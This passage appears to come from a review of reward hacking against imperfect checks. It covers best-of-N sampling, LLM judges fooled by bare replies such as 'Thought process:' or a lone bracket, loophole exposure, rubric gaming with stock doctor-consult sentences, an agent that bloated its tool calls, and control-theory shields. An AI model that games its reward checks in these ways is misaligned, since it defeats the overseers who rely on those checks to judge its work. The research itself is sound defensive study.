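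A limit on KL divergence would do little to prevent this rise in approved harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites an upper bound of ln N − (N − 1)/N on the divergence from the frozen model under best-of-N sampling. For 1,000 candidates the bound is 5.9 nats, well within the limits of 10 and 20 nats discussed earlier, yet the rate of approved harm has risen from 0.5% to 99.3%.

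The result depends on harmful actions earning more reward than harmless ones. As Wahi points out, a scorer that overrates every answer by the same amount does no damage, because the ranking stays the same. The result also depends on the program choosing the most rewarding approved candidate. If it takes the first approved candidate instead, about 0.5% of its choices are harmful, no matter how many candidates it is allowed to draw.

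Even that rule has a limit. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied it in programs that write code and retry until it passes a set of tests. More attempts cannot lower the chance that an answer that passes the tests is wrong. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar turning point when a program picks the highest-scoring answer. In its simulations, the true quality of the chosen answer eventually fell as the number of candidates grew, and choosing less greedily reduced the loss.

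However, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that checks built from language models make mistakes that are neither uniform nor independent. Suppose all the misses in the example came from one request in 200, for which every candidate was harmful and the check approved them all. Drawing more candidates would then make no difference, and the rate of harm would stay at 0.5%. But a learner can remember a consistent error and use it again.

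### Learners that exploit frozen judges

Developers often use a frozen model as the source of reward, which gives the learner thousands of chances to find the model's errors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recounts earlier work by Gao and colleagues, which found that the gap between a learned reward and true quality grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger. Newer studies identify the errors that learners find.

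*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a model stopped solving problems and started answering with bare openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, a language model with 72 billion weights, marked these replies as correct even though it had been given the correct answer. On one set of questions, Llama-3-70B accepted "Thought process:" 73% of the time, compared with 29% for GPT-4o and 0.5% for Claude 4. The researchers then trained new judges on 20,000 empty openings labelled as wrong. These judges rejected nearly all such replies, including kinds they hadn't seen in training, but on one benchmark the larger judge still accepted a lone comma 5.1% of the time. That rate lies between the one-in-ten and one-in-a-hundred miss rates of the two checks in the worked example.

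Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which error a learner would exploit first. They multiplied how often the starting model produces a pattern by how often the judge accepts it and by the number of answers per training step, and called the result *exposure*. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and passes 60% of the time earns about six undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that passes 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of answers earns fewer than one.

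Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six. The danger of a loophole depends on the starting model as well as the check, so testing the check alone can misidentify the most dangerous loophole.

A check's overall accuracy can also mislead. One judge in the study was 97.9% accurate on a standard test, and the model it was built from was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, learners exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the original model in only one. The more accurate judge accepted a lone opening bracket as the answer to 63% of problems, while the original model accepted it for 13%. An ordinary accuracy test contains few such answers, but a learner can produce them every time.

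Patching a loophole delayed exploitation only briefly. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the pattern the learner had exploited before. The learner began exploiting a different pattern 10 and 20 steps later than exploitation had begun in the original runs.

Other results from the study are more reassuring. The model almost never produced the patterns naturally, so the researchers had to teach it to use them beforehand. Without this training, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. None appeared on easy problems either, where honest answers already earned plenty of reward. A newer judge, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted only one of the 14 patterns more than 1% of the time. But the learner had just 1.5 billion weights, and a more capable one might invent patterns outside these 14.

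### When the check applies the wrong rule

Many useful answers can't be compared with a single correct one, so developers give the judge a *rubric*, a list of things a good answer should contain. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions under a weak judge and a strong one. Every 25 steps, they measured how much of the learner's newly gained credit on rubric items was unanimously rejected by three leading models.

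During training, the share of undeserved credit on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. A better check can therefore stop exploitation from growing, at least over a training run of this length.

Even the strong judge could not make up for the rubric's flaws. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), which summarises the same study, reports that judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise, because about 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including particular statements. Safety items had the same flaw, since a model could satisfy one by adding a stock sentence about consulting a doctor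 without assessing the patient's risk.

Such failures are hard to see during training because the reward still goes up. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show mathematically that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect the wrong answers that a fixed check accepts. Outside audits can supply the missing information. In their experiments, auditing only some of the answers reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

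*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, describes such a correction. During training, an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its tool calls, which led the judge to approve them by mistake. Adding a check on the style of the output stopped this. People had to read the agent's output and then change the check, and a completely frozen system would not have allowed that change.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives some reason for optimism about imperfect checks. In its mathematical model, errors merely slow learning if the check separates right answers from wrong ones well enough. Wrong answers take over only below that threshold. The model fits the difference between the strong and weak judges better than it fits the lone bracket, where one particular wrong answer passed most of the time.

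### Shields and safety filters

Control engineers can sometimes prove that a check will hold, because they have a model of the system it protects. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, call such a check a *shield*. One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second whether it is open or closed. Once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds.

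A check that looked only one second ahead would let the learner open the valve at 97 litres, and the tank could overflow before the valve was allowed to close. The shield forbids opening it above 93 litres, since three seconds at the maximum inflow add 6 litres. The researchers find such limits by treating the problem as a game between the controller and the environment. A program computes every state from which the controller can stay safe whatever the environment does, and the shield blocks any action that might lead outside those states.

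The proof holds regardless of how the learner works or what reward it receives. Even a learner that compares a million actions can't find one that this shield wrongly approves, because there are none. Of the checks described here, only a correct shield rules out a policy entirely, while the others penalize it or make it hard to discover.

The guarantee assumes that the model covers everything the environment can do. If a faulty pipe let in 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the tank to 102. The proof would still be valid, because any behaviour outside the model counts as a success for the shield. The shield also enforces only the rule it has, so it would not stop a learner from letting the water get dangerously hot unless someone had written a rule about temperature.

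A shield can also leave the learner with no disposition towards safety that would remain if someone switched the shield off. In one version, the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, and the learner receives the reward as if its own choice had worked. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the learner then never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield must stay on after training.

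Engineers often have to estimate the model from data. Suppose an action has caused no accidents in 100 trials. A shield built on the observed frequency would treat the action as perfectly safe, although a standard 95% confidence interval allows an accident rate of up to 3.6%. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes shields that assume the worst probabilities consistent with the data. In simulated tests, these shields met the required level of safety, while shields built on observed frequencies often fell short when data were limited. Agents using the cautious shields earned less reward until more data were available, and with very little data the researchers could not build the shields.

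Their shields also limit the probability of breaking a rule over a whole run. Each risky action uses up part of a fixed allowance, so the learner can't keep taking small risks indefinitely. A check that judged actions separately and allowed a 0.1% risk on each would permit a 63% chance of at least one violation in 1,000 actions.

For robots and other moving machines, engineers use *safety filters*, which predict where a command will lead and alter it if necessary. Here too, the weak point is the model used to make the prediction. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that small deviations from the model can make a filter fail, and they add a way for the system to recover. Engineers also often design a filter for a simplified version of a robot, and the differences from the full version can lead to accidents. Compton, Cohen and Ames (2024), in *Learning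 for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, simulated the full robot to learn how much extra margin the filter needed, then tested the result on a real hopping robot.

A language-model agent that sends emails and edits files acts in a world much harder to model than a water tank. A builder can still shield narrow parts of its work where the rule is simple and the program can measure everything the rule depends on. For example, a payment system can enforce a limit of $1,000 a day by keeping a running total. A limit of $1,000 on each payment would be easier to check, but a learner could get around it by sending $999 repeatedly.
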